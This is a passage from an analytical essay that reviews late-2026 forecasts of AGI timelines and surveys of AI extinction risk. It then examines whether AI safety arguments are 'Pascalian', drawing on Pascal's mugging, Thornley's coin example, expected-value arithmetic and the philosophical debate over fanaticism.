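Other forecasters also shortened their timelines in November. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, a forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of these forecasters changed their minds after reading the same METR report. They also don't all mean the same thing by a timeline. Mowshowitz lists six events a timeline might refer to, including the first system with some particular ability, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and everyone's death.

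### The case for later dates

Tadepalli at first largely confirmed METR's findings, but came to think that people were drawing too much from them (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). METR studied whether AI is speeding up AI research. Many people who expect AGI to take a long time accept that it might, but doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that beats experts at everything. That step may need data from hospitals, courts and factories, which a laboratory can't produce through reasoning alone. METR's report contains no evidence about this step. If Tadepalli is right, the forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027 could come true and AGI could still be many years off.

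Tadepalli also thinks AI explains less of the speed-up than METR guessed. Some of the speed-up may come from extra computing power for experiments, a possibility METR did not rule out. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. In a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, progress is 1.24 times as fast if this computing power is twice its trend level.

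Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times faster at their work. Tadepalli calculates that if the gain were even sevenfold, Anthropic would do better to dismiss 98% of its researchers than to give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which implies that each researcher works about 1.3 times as fast and that overall progress is about 1.1 times as fast. OpenAI's question used an older AI model as the alternative, rather than no AI, so the full effect must be larger. Multiplying 1.24 by 1.1 gives about 1.4, which is well below METR's 1.9 but within the range that METR's other assumptions allow. The objection weakens but does not eliminate the evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

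Explicit low probabilities for early AGI have become harder to find. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives about 6% for "powerful AI" by early 2027, but it predates METR's report and concerns an earlier deadline than the end of 2027. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 25 leading researchers from companies and universities disagreed about when AI might automate AI research and whether an explosive acceleration would follow.

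### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

The best-known attempt to estimate the probability of human extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes its design. The 169 participants were 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, and 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events over short periods. Over four stages, they made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

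The median AI expert put the probability of human extinction caused by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to the online reference work Longterm Wiki. If extinction means the death of everyone now alive, those probabilities imply 240 million and 30 million expected deaths. Individual estimates differed even more, as in the hundredfold gap that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss. The two groups argued for four months, with prizes for persuasion, but their estimates barely converged.

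Some participants' accounts suggest that the disagreement persisted because the arguments were poor, though it may also be too deep for any argument to settle. Commenting on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one participant recalled that only about a third of the team joined the discussion, and claimed to have been counted as a superforecaster without being one. A biologist who took part as an expert went along with everyone else on the AI questions. Another participant complained that most of those worried about AI had only a surface knowledge of machine learning, but added that the organisers had noticed the problem and had since run a second exercise on AI alone, with far more effort to trace the disagreement to its sources. These are anecdotes from a handful of people, but they suggest that the medians reflect what participants believed when they arrived more than what they would believe after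 a serious debate.

All the forecasts were final by 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. They covered topics such as renewable energy, bioweapons and AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do. The experts and the superforecasters did about equally well over all 38, according to the Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, but they differed on AI. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that happened, and experts 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki's summary. Good forecasters also give low probabilities to some things that happen, so a low average doesn't by itself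 show poor forecasting. The difference between the groups is stronger evidence, because both faced the same questions and the experts did much better.

Later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that AI experts underestimated progress, but by less than superforecasters and the public did. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

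Company leaders and scenario writers have tended to err in the other direction, predicting progress too early. Todd suggests that whatever AI company leaders promise within six months usually takes six to eighteen. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, and later raised the figure to 75%. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions. Of the five it had settled by August 2026, only one came true, a gold medal for AI at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included claims that AI would replace radiologists and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Prominent predictions tend to be bold, so this sample is biased, and five predictions would prove little anyway.

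The tendency to underestimate the speed of AI progress may be recent. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that AI experts in an older survey had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* that most median forecasts were fairly close even for 2025. The one large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

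It is tempting to infer that superforecasters, having been too slow about AI, must also have been too relaxed about extinction. The inference is weaker than it seems. Leaving aside extinction by less capable AI, their estimate is the product of two probabilities:

chance of extinction by AI before 2100 = chance of AGI before 2100 × chance that AGI then causes extinction by 2100.

Progress on benchmarks bears mainly on the first probability, that AGI arrives. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving AGI a 50% chance this century. Raising that chance to 100% would only double the result, to 0.76%. This correction alone could raise 0.38% to the experts' 3% only if the superforecaster had given AGI less than a 13% chance. Most of the gap probably comes from the second probability, how dangerous AGI would be, which none of the benchmark questions tested.

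The risk in the next few years depends much more on when AGI arrives. If the chance that early AGI causes extinction stays the same, raising the probability of early AGI from 10% to 50% makes extinction from it five times as likely. Faster progress could also make AGI more dangerous by leaving less time to learn how to control it. Lifland and colleagues believe that companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher, that is, to give it aims that match what people want. A forecaster's record of predicting benchmark results does little to confirm or refute that belief, because it is a judgement about safety research.

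### Newer estimates of catastrophe

The usual reference for AI researchers' views is still a 2023 survey in which 1,321 of them estimated the chance of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). The question with the 5% median had no end date, so its results can't be compared directly with the tournament's forecasts for 2100. It also included disempowerment, which the tournament's extinction figures did not.

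Estimates depend on who answers at least as much as on the wording. When the audience at a public event at Harvard University answered nearly the same question, their median was around 50%, ten times that of the researchers. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are presumably more worried than most, and AI had also advanced a good deal in the more than two years between the surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mentions both explanations.

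*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts, answering in three rounds, judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing much changed. This is less alarming than it appears, because a catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A million deaths would be terrible, but it is about one eight-thousandth of humanity, and a bad enough cyberattack could cause $100 billion in losses without killing anyone.

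The newest survey, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question. Since the models learned from human writing, their answers are better evidence of what people have written about the risk than of its size.

Individual researchers at the leading companies have given higher numbers, several of them publicly in 2026. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some of these. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment at Anthropic, sees a greater than 10% chance of extinction within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10%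 or more, and calls that "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly in the very near term.

These people know the newest systems better than almost anyone, and some have seen models that the public has not. But they chose to speak and, as Narayanan and Kapoor would point out, to work on AI, so their estimates can't be taken as the profession's. Concern does seem to have spread beyond them, however. In a survey reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced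 AI, though one can favour that without thinking extinction likely.

### Which of these probabilities are low

Narayanan and Kapoor would keep all such numbers out of policy. For anyone who does use them, "low-probability" no longer fits the best-known forecasters' late-2026 forecasts of early AGI, though it fit the 2023 survey fairly well. Large groups of experts and forecasters have given low median estimates of the risk of extinction, though most of these estimates are older. Many safety researchers' estimates are not low. Even the lowest figure, 0.38%, is about 1 in 260. The table's 10% cutoff for "low" is arbitrary, and most patients would consider even a 5% chance of dying in an operation high.

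| Event | Probability | Who holds it | Date of estimate | Low? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | 35–65% | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | No |
| Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | More likely than not | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | No |
| Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% | Mowshowitz | November 2026 | No |
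| Superhuman AI | Expected about 2028, previously 2031 | Sentinel | November 2026 | No |
| Superintelligence in 2027 | "Not likely" | Tadepalli | November 2026 | Perhaps |
| "Powerful AI" by early 2027 | About 6% | Redwood Research | Before METR's report | Yes |
| Machines outperform people at every task by 2027 | 10% | AI researchers, combined | 2023 | Borderline |
| Extinction by AI before 2100 | 0.38% | Median superforecaster | 2022 | Yes |
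| Extinction by AI before 2100 | 3% | Median AI expert in the tournament | 2022 | Yes |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment, no end date | 5% | Median AI researcher | 2023 | Yes |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment, no end date | About 50% | Median member of a Harvard audience | Published March 2026 | No |
| Extinction within a decade | Over 10% | Evan Hubinger | 2026 | No |
| Extinction within three years, without regulation or a slowdown | 70% | Marcus Williams | September 2026 | No |
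| A million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks | 272 AI experts | Late 2025 | No, but a far smaller catastrophe |

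## When a probability is too small to count

Even the median superforecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100, 0.38%, is higher than many risks people take trouble to avoid. Yet critics often call the argument from stakes "Pascalian", meaning that it relies on a probability too small to act on, however much is at stake. Whether they are right depends on what goes wrong in the two arguments that gave the word its meaning.

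### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that belief in God is the best bet even for someone who has no proof that God exists. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager*, the argument has three premises. Believing brings an infinite reward if God exists, and every other outcome has some finite value. The probability p that God exists is greater than zero. And people should do whatever has the highest expected value. Then

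expected value of believing = p × ∞ + (1 − p) × (a finite value) = ∞,

while not believing has only a finite expected value. The size of p makes no difference. Someone who puts it at one in a trillion gets the same answer as someone who puts it at a half.

The best-known reply to Pascal's wager is that it leaves out other possible gods. If a god might let only atheists into heaven, then not believing also has infinite expected value, and the calculation no longer favors either choice. Another reply is to deny that any reward is infinite.

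The second reply doesn't work against Pascal's mugging, a finite version of the problem that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents it as a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger offers to come back tomorrow with ten times the contents of Pascal's wallet if Pascal hands it over. Pascal gives this a 1 in 1,000 chance, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal can reasonably answer that a stranger who might just possibly bring 100 livres is much less likely to bring 20,000, and probably doesn't have that much.

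The mugger then claims to have magic powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so a promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days would be a fair bet. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal hands over the wallet because he expects to gain 100 happy days on average and lose only one.

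Pascal's mistake, if he made one, was to assign the same probability to every promise before he heard how large the prize was. If N is the size of the prize and p(N) is the probability of getting it, the offer is worth p(N) × N. Raising the prize therefore helps the mugger only if N grows faster than p(N) shrinks. If p(N) halves whenever N doubles, the offer is always worth the same. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* describes a rule of this kind, in which the chance that anyone has the power to affect 10ⁿ people is roughly 1 in 10ⁿ.

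Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) explains how a tiny probability of an enormous harm can dominate even a careful reasoner's decisions. Suppose someone uses Solomonoff induction, a strict form of Occam's razor that halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit it takes to describe. A typical number around 2ⁿ takes about n bits to write down, so the penalty of 2⁻ⁿ cancels its size. But some gigantic numbers have very short descriptions. In Donald Knuth's arrow notation, 3↑↑3 means 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high. Yudkowsky's mugger demands five dollars and threatens to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. Adding an arrow takes only a few bits, so it lowers the probability by a modest factor, but it multiplies the number of victims by more than anyone could ever write out. Yudkowsky had no satisfactory solution and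 asked philosophers for one.

If only living people count, the stakes of AGI are limited to about 8 billion lives, and an advocate who wants the bet to look better has to argue for a higher probability. If future lives also count, the limit is far higher. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour imagines a stranger in a pub who tells one of Pascal's descendants that humanity will perish unless he buys the stranger a pint. The stranger says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague, and that the brewery, which also develops vaccines, is £2 short on its electricity bill. The descendant gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, so the probability of the whole story is one in a quadrillion. But if ten quadrillion people could live on Earth over the next billion years, buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

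The descendant objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out before the billion years are over. That divides the value of the pint by a hundred, to a tenth of a life. With 20,000 days in a life, this is still 2,000 days for £2. (The mugger mistakenly says 200.) Even a 1% chance of lasting that long is optimistic. If the risk of extinction were the same in every century, a 1% chance of survival would require a risk of about 1 in 2 million per century, far below the 0.01% used earlier as the hopeful case.

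Balfour's mugger then points out that every action has some tiny chance of destroying humanity. The road to one supermarket passes a diplomatic building, where a careless driver might hit an envoy who was about to prevent a nuclear war. The descendant replies that the other supermarket's bright orange packaging might put some future leader in a rash mood. There is no reason to expect the two risks to cancel exactly, and the slightest difference between them, multiplied by ten quadrillion lives, outweighs every ordinary reason for choosing one supermarket over the other. Some philosophers would avoid this problem by ignoring probabilities below a threshold. The problem is not specific to AGI, since it arises for anyone who counts all future lives and maximises expected value.

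### How small is too small

Yudkowsky came to think that people were misusing the comparison. *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, a 2009 essay, uses the example of cryonics, which means freezing people who have died in the hope that future doctors will revive them. When someone says that cryonics might add a thousand years of life, someone else will call it Pascal's wager. These critics seem to reason that, because the payoff is large enough for the argument to work even with a tiny probability, the probability must be tiny and the idea can be ignored. But a large payoff is no evidence of a low probability. In Yudkowsky's view, the original wager fails because the God of one particular religion is very improbable and equally improbable gods offer the opposite rewards. One can accept Yudkowsky's argument and still think that cryonics won't work.

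Aviation helps show how small a risk must be before sensible people ignore it. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, so the chance of a failure on a typical trip is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The chance that such a failure leads to a fatal crash is below 1 in a million. Airlines still use planes that can land on one engine, and pilots practise engine failures in simulators and plan for one before every take-off. Few passengers would consider these precautions a case of Pascal's mugging.

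| Probability | Familiar comparison | Figure from the debate about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Guessing the last digit of a phone number | Hubinger's minimum for extinction within a decade |
| 1 in 100 | Having coeliac disease | Chappell's minimum for ASI within five years |
| 1 in 260 | Slightly likelier than guessing a stranger's birthday | Median superforecaster's estimate of extinction by AI before 2100 |
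| 1 in 20,000 | Engine failure on one flight | Chance that the invented research programme makes a difference |
| 1 in a million | Upper limit for a fatal crash from engine failure on one flight | None |
| 1 in 100 million | Casting the deciding vote among 100 million voters | Chance that the invented researcher below makes a difference |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion | 53 heads in a row | None, but Pascal's figure for the mugger |
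| 1 in 10²⁰ | About 66 heads in a row | None |

It seems safe to say that no probability above 1 in a million is Pascalian. A 1 in 10²⁰ chance of saving 10⁴⁰ lives, by contrast, has the same expected value as saving 10²⁰ lives for certain, but hardly anyone would be indifferent between the two. Probabilities between these two are debatable. The chance that an asteroid large enough to end civilisation hits Earth in any given century is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million, and most people are glad that astronomers look for such asteroids.

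It makes more sense to apply a cutoff to a policy or a whole effort than to each step, because almost any risk becomes negligible if one divides it into small enough pieces. Suppose crossing a road without looking is a hundred times as dangerous as the average crossing. In Britain, each such crossing would then carry about an 8 in a million risk of injury, which is easy to dismiss. But a person who did it once a day for 70 years would have nearly a one in five chance of being injured.

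Some people who worry about AI set the threshold much higher than 1 in a million. They have said that if all the scenarios in which early AGI rapidly gains large new capabilities had a combined probability of only 1%, those scenarios would deserve little attention, because too many likelier dangers compete for the same time and money. This is a claim about priorities, not an objection to Pascalian reasoning. The threshold seems too high. Ten independent risks of extinction at 1% each add up to a risk of almost 10%, which a society would ignore if it dismissed every 1% risk. In any case, the leading forecasters of late 2026 give early AGI a probability far above 1%.

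### The coin at the end of time

People who hear that AI safety is a Pascal's mugging usually answer that the probability of catastrophe is high. In *AI safety can be a Pascal’s mugging even if p(doom) is high*, published in April 2026, Thornley argues that this misses the point. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of a catastrophe from AI.)

The argument rests on a story in which God will flip a coin at the end of time. If it lands heads, everyone goes to heaven, and if it lands tails, everyone goes to hell. Everyone knows this. In a dark alley, a stranger promises to make the coin land heads if you hand over your wallet. You give this a probability of 1 in a bajillion, but the stranger reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. You say that this sounds a lot like a Pascal's mugging. The stranger replies that it can't be one, because the probability that everyone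 goes to hell is 50%.

Nobody would pay because of that reply. Handing over the wallet changes the outcome only if the coin would have landed tails and the stranger is telling the truth, and the 50% concerns only the coin. Similarly, the probability of a catastrophe from AI can be 50%, or 90%, and a particular person's chance of preventing it can still be Pascalian. Thornley is clearly right that the chance of making a difference is what matters, and it is common to confuse it with the probability of catastrophe.

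Thornley nonetheless thinks most readers' chance of averting a catastrophe is high enough, because the outcome is still open and they are at most about four steps from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is weak support, because if each of four people in a chain had a 1% chance of passing your influence on, the chain would work 1 time in 100 million. People who want the opposite policy have chains of acquaintances too. Still, 1 in 100 million is much better than the stranger's odds.

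One commenter on the essay noted that the argument is usually about what society or the US government should do, rather than what one person should do with a career. Thornley agreed that if the risk is high, a government uncontroversially has a good chance of reducing it. Another commenter argued that the charge fails when many tiny contributions add up to a large one. If ten thousand altruists could together cut the risk substantially, they would be foolish to all do nothing because each one's share is small.

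Yudkowsky makes the same point in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, although he otherwise argues against long shots there and predicts that people who build their lives around odds of 1 in 10,000 will fail. In any large effort that either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar or hour has only a small chance of deciding the result. Yudkowsky would call such a contribution Pascalian only if the whole effort had a tiny chance of success.

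This gives a fairly good test for telling a researcher from a victim of the mugger. A million more wallets would not make the stranger's story more likely to be true, because they have no effect on whether the stranger can control God's coin. A million more researchers might well make AGI safer. They might also fail, if the problem is beyond them or the companies ignore what they find, so we still have to ask how likely the whole effort is to succeed. If it has a good chance, there is nothing unusual about each researcher contributing only a small share, but if it is hopeless, the number of people involved doesn't make joining more reasonable.

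### One researcher and one voter

Take an invented researcher. The probability of early AGI is 10%, the probability that it kills everyone if it comes is 10%, and there is a one in a million chance that the researcher's work would prevent this. The chance of making a difference is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.000001 = 0.00000001, or 1 in 100 million,

and multiplied by 8 billion lives this comes to 80 lives in expectation. The two probabilities that people usually argue about are both 10%, and nearly all of the smallness comes from the third.

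Saving eighty lives is an excellent result for one career, but not an astronomical one. If a charity can save a life for $5,000, someone who gives it $10,000 a year for 40 years also saves 80 people, and with far more confidence. So the small probability doesn't rule the research out, but it reduces the expected benefit enough that the research has to compete with other good things a person could do. If early AGI is as likely as the leading forecasters think, the estimate rises to about 400 lives.

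The standard comparison is with voting, which the Effective Altruism Forum's *Pascal's mugging* entry likens to work on existential risk. In an election with N voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote is roughly k/N, where k is between 1 and 10 depending on how close the race is. With 100 million voters and k equal to 1, this is 1 in 100 million, the same as the researcher's chance. If the better party would make each of 300 million people $100 better off, the vote is worth $300 to the population in expectation, enough to justify an hour in a queue. In a country ten times as large, the chance would be ten times smaller and the benefit ten times larger, so the vote would be worth the same. The probability that the mugger will deliver must likewise fall in proportion to the offer, or the mugger could profit by raising it.

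The comparison shows that sensible people act on chances of 1 in 100 million, but it makes the researcher's case look stronger than it is. A research career takes decades, not the hour it takes to vote. The researcher's figure of one in a million also isn't based on any evidence, whereas the voter's chance is estimated from polls and thousands of past elections.

A voter can also be wrong about which party is better. Someone who is only 60% sure should value the vote at $60 instead of $300, because a 40% chance of doing harm cancels most of the 60% chance of doing good. A voter who is 50% sure has no reason to expect the vote to do more good than harm.

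### When the work may cause the catastrophe

One reply to Thornley applied this worry to AI. The stranger in the alley either fixes the coin or does nothing, but people who work on AI safety may also cause the disaster they want to prevent. Many of them believe that some respected colleagues are doing so, though they disagree about which ones. Thornley accepted that the calculation should include both the chance of preventing the disaster and the chance of causing it.

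Including them takes one more number. Let q be the probability of early AGI and c the probability that it ends in catastrophe if nobody interferes. Let a be the chance that the researcher's work turns a catastrophe into a good outcome, and h the chance that it turns a good outcome into a catastrophe. The net reduction in risk is

q × [c × a − (1 − c) × h].

The work can help only in the cases that were going to end badly, and can do harm only in those that were going to end well. With c at 10%, there are nine times as many of the latter. The researcher's a is one in a million, and the result for different values of h is:

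| Chance of turning a good outcome into a catastrophe | Net lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80 |
| 1 in 100 million | About 73 |
| 1 in 20 million | 44 |
| 1 in 9 million | 0 |
| 1 in a million | −640 |

The expected effect changes sign when h is one ninth of a. A researcher who is as likely to ruin a good outcome as to rescue a bad one therefore does much more harm than good on average.

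The work reduces the risk overall only if h/a is less than c/(1 − c). The probability of early AGI, q, affects how much good or harm the work does, but not which of the two it does. That depends partly on the probability of catastrophe, c. If c is 1%, the work has to be more than 99 times as likely to rescue a bad outcome as to ruin a good one. If c is 50%, it only has to be more likely to help than to harm, and if c is 90%, even clumsy interventions are worth trying as long as h is less than nine times a. So the people whom Thornley corrects were partly right, because a high probability of catastrophe makes any difference you make more likely to be good, even though it doesn't prove that you can make one.

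The condition becomes stricter if the work could also bring AGI forward, because it might then do harm in the 90% of cases where AGI would otherwise have arrived later. Research that makes AI systems more reliable, and therefore easier to sell, could have this effect. No one has measured h for any kind of safety work. It is presumably smaller for research on how models behave than for attempts to change which country builds AGI first, but a may also be smaller for that research.

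### What people mean by "Pascalian"

The word now covers at least three complaints, and an answer to one of them is usually no answer to the others.

Published estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe are too high to dismiss as negligible. Even the superforecasters' median is several thousand times the cautious cutoff of 1 in a million, and someone who puts the risk at one in a billion needs an argument that AI experts and superforecasters have both missed. The objection that the probability is too small is stronger against arguments that count all future lives, because those arguments also depend on humanity surviving for millions of years. The probability of that may be tiny, and a high risk of extinction this century makes it smaller.

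Others mean that one person's influence is too small. That is true of nearly everyone, though much less so of governments and the heads of AI companies. But a single vote, safety inspection or pilot's briefing is also unlikely to change an outcome, and we still generally think people should do these things. The sensible response is to multiply the stakes by the small influence and check whether the result still outweighs the downsides of acting.

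The remaining complaint, and what many sceptics seem to mean by "Pascalian", is that the numbers have no evidence behind them. A small probability can be taken seriously if observation supports it. If astronomers could show from decades of data that a new telescope had a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction, one could accept the figure and decide whether the telescope was worth its price. Pascal had no such evidence for his one in 10 quadrillion. If he had said one in 10³⁰ instead, no fact about the world would have contradicted him, but the expected value of the offer he accepted would have fallen from 100 happy days to a trillionth of one, and the mugger would have had to promise more to persuade him.

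For AI, this complaint applies least to the probability of early AGI, which forecasters can at least estimate by extrapolating trends, and most to the chance of making a difference. If the hypothetical researcher's chance of preventing a catastrophe is one in a billion instead of one in a million, the career saves 0.08 lives in expectation instead of 80, and nobody currently knows which probability is closer to the truth.

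Invented numbers can also be too low. Yudkowsky retells a story about the physicist Enrico Fermi, who dismissed a nuclear chain reaction as a remote possibility. His colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi answered that 10% was not remote if they might die of it. The usual moral is that a 10% risk deserves attention, but Yudkowsky asks where the 10% came from, since nothing in the physics of the time made a chain reaction unlikely. He suspects Fermi would have said 1% if he had foreseen Rabi's reply.

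## Whether vast value can outweigh any improbability

Even with perfect evidence that an action had a 1 in 10¹² chance of preventing human extinction, people could still disagree about whether to take it or to save a thousand people for certain. Fanaticism is the view that any chance of a large enough good, however small the chance, is better than a smaller good for certain. More exactly, for any finite good x and any probability p above zero, there is a finite good y such that a p chance of y, with nothing otherwise, is better than x for certain.

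Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on value must accept fanaticism, the view that any probability p above zero of a large enough prize y is better than a certain gain x. The prize only has to be larger than x/p. For a 1 in 10¹² chance to be better than saving a thousand lives for certain, the prize has to exceed 10¹⁵ lives. The 8 billion people now alive are far fewer than that, so fanaticism does not by itself favour every long shot.

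### The devil's tickets

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and cuts its probability by only 0.1%, so refusing seems foolish. But after 50,000 trades, the person will almost certainly die the same night.

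| Trades | Years on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 1 followed by 693 zeros | 1 in 2 |
| 4,603 | 1 followed by 4,603 zeros | 1 in 100 |
| 27,617 | 1 followed by 27,617 zeros | 1 in 10¹² |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | About 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

The story generalizes to any theory on which some increase in the payoff always makes up for a 0.1% cut in its probability. Start with any certain good x. Some larger good at 99.9% is better than x, some still larger good at 99.8% is better than that, and enough cuts bring the probability below any positive p. Suppose we also assume transitivity, which means that when one option is better than another, it is also better than everything the other is better than. Then the last gamble in the chain is better than x, so the theory implies fanaticism.

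A theory can therefore avoid fanaticism only by rejecting transitivity or by implying that at some point no prize, however large, makes up for a slight cut in probability. Beckstead and Thomas call theories of the latter kind "timid" and fanatical theories "reckless". The same reasoning works with cuts of a billionth, so timid theories imply that at some point no prize makes up for even a cut that small. The reasoning also works for harms, with years of suffering in place of years of happiness.

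Rejecting transitivity can lead to repeated losses. Someone who prefers each ticket to the one before, but the first ticket to the last, would pay a small fee for every trade and another to get the first ticket back, and would then be ready to start over. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to reject transitivity, though they concede that their paradox is a reason to take that option more seriously.

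Fanaticism has its own problems. If a tiny chance of a vast finite good is better than a smaller certain good, the same chance of an infinite good must be too. So a fanatic prefers any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are nearly sure that infinite value is impossible. They could build a utopia, but as fanatics they would probably spend almost everything looking for the infinite payoff, and would stop only if they became completely certain that it did not exist.

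### Arguments for fanaticism

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) accepts fanaticism anyway, arguing that "the cure is worse than the disease". Most people first object that fanaticism is absurd. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor, and cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as when it had a 1 in a million chance.

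Wilkinson's continuum argument is a version of the devil's chain, with lives saved instead of years lived. Wilkinson admits that it will not convince everyone, because a critic may find it easier to refuse one of the trades than to accept the conclusion they lead to. The other arguments are meant to show that refusing a trade has worse consequences than it seems.

One of them uses scale independence, the principle that multiplying all the values in two gambles by the same number does not change which is better. For example, if a 90% chance of saving two people is better than saving one for certain, then a 90% chance of saving 2 million is better than saving 1 million for certain. Suppose an opponent of fanaticism believes that no prize at odds of 1 in 10¹² is better than saving a million people. Under scale independence, the opponent must also accept that no prize at those odds is better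 than saving even one person. If some prize V were better, then the same chance of a million times V would be better than saving a million people, which the opponent has denied.

The opponent might answer that a 1 in 10¹² chance of a prize, however great, is never better than a certain good, even a minute's relief from a headache. That respects scale independence, but it implies that an imperceptible difference in probability would outweigh any difference in value. If we go up from 1 in 10¹² to certainty in steps, however small, there must be two neighbouring probabilities such that no prize at the lower one is better than the most trivial good at the higher one, because otherwise the devil's chain would still work.

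The objection from ancient Egypt is that an upper limit on how much total value can count would make some choices depend on lives that nobody can change. If what matters is the total value of everything that ever happens, the total includes the lives of the ancient Egyptians, which seem irrelevant to a choice between two charities today. But if there is a limit and the Egyptians lived wonderfully well, the world is closer to it and further good adds less. This can reverse the ranking of two options, so a donor might have to find out how well the Egyptians lived before choosing a charity.

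Some theories avoid this because adding the same fixed amount to every outcome never changes their rankings. Wilkinson argues that these theories still face a problem when there is the right kind of uncertainty about the distant past. A long shot can then offer a better chance than the sure thing of reaching any given total, and hardly any theory denies that such an option is better. Wilkinson imagines that the uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley and that years of excavation would remove it. An opponent of fanaticism would have to call the long shot better before the excavation, even though any possible finding would lead the same opponent to conclude that it was no better than the sure thing.

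### Russell's criticism

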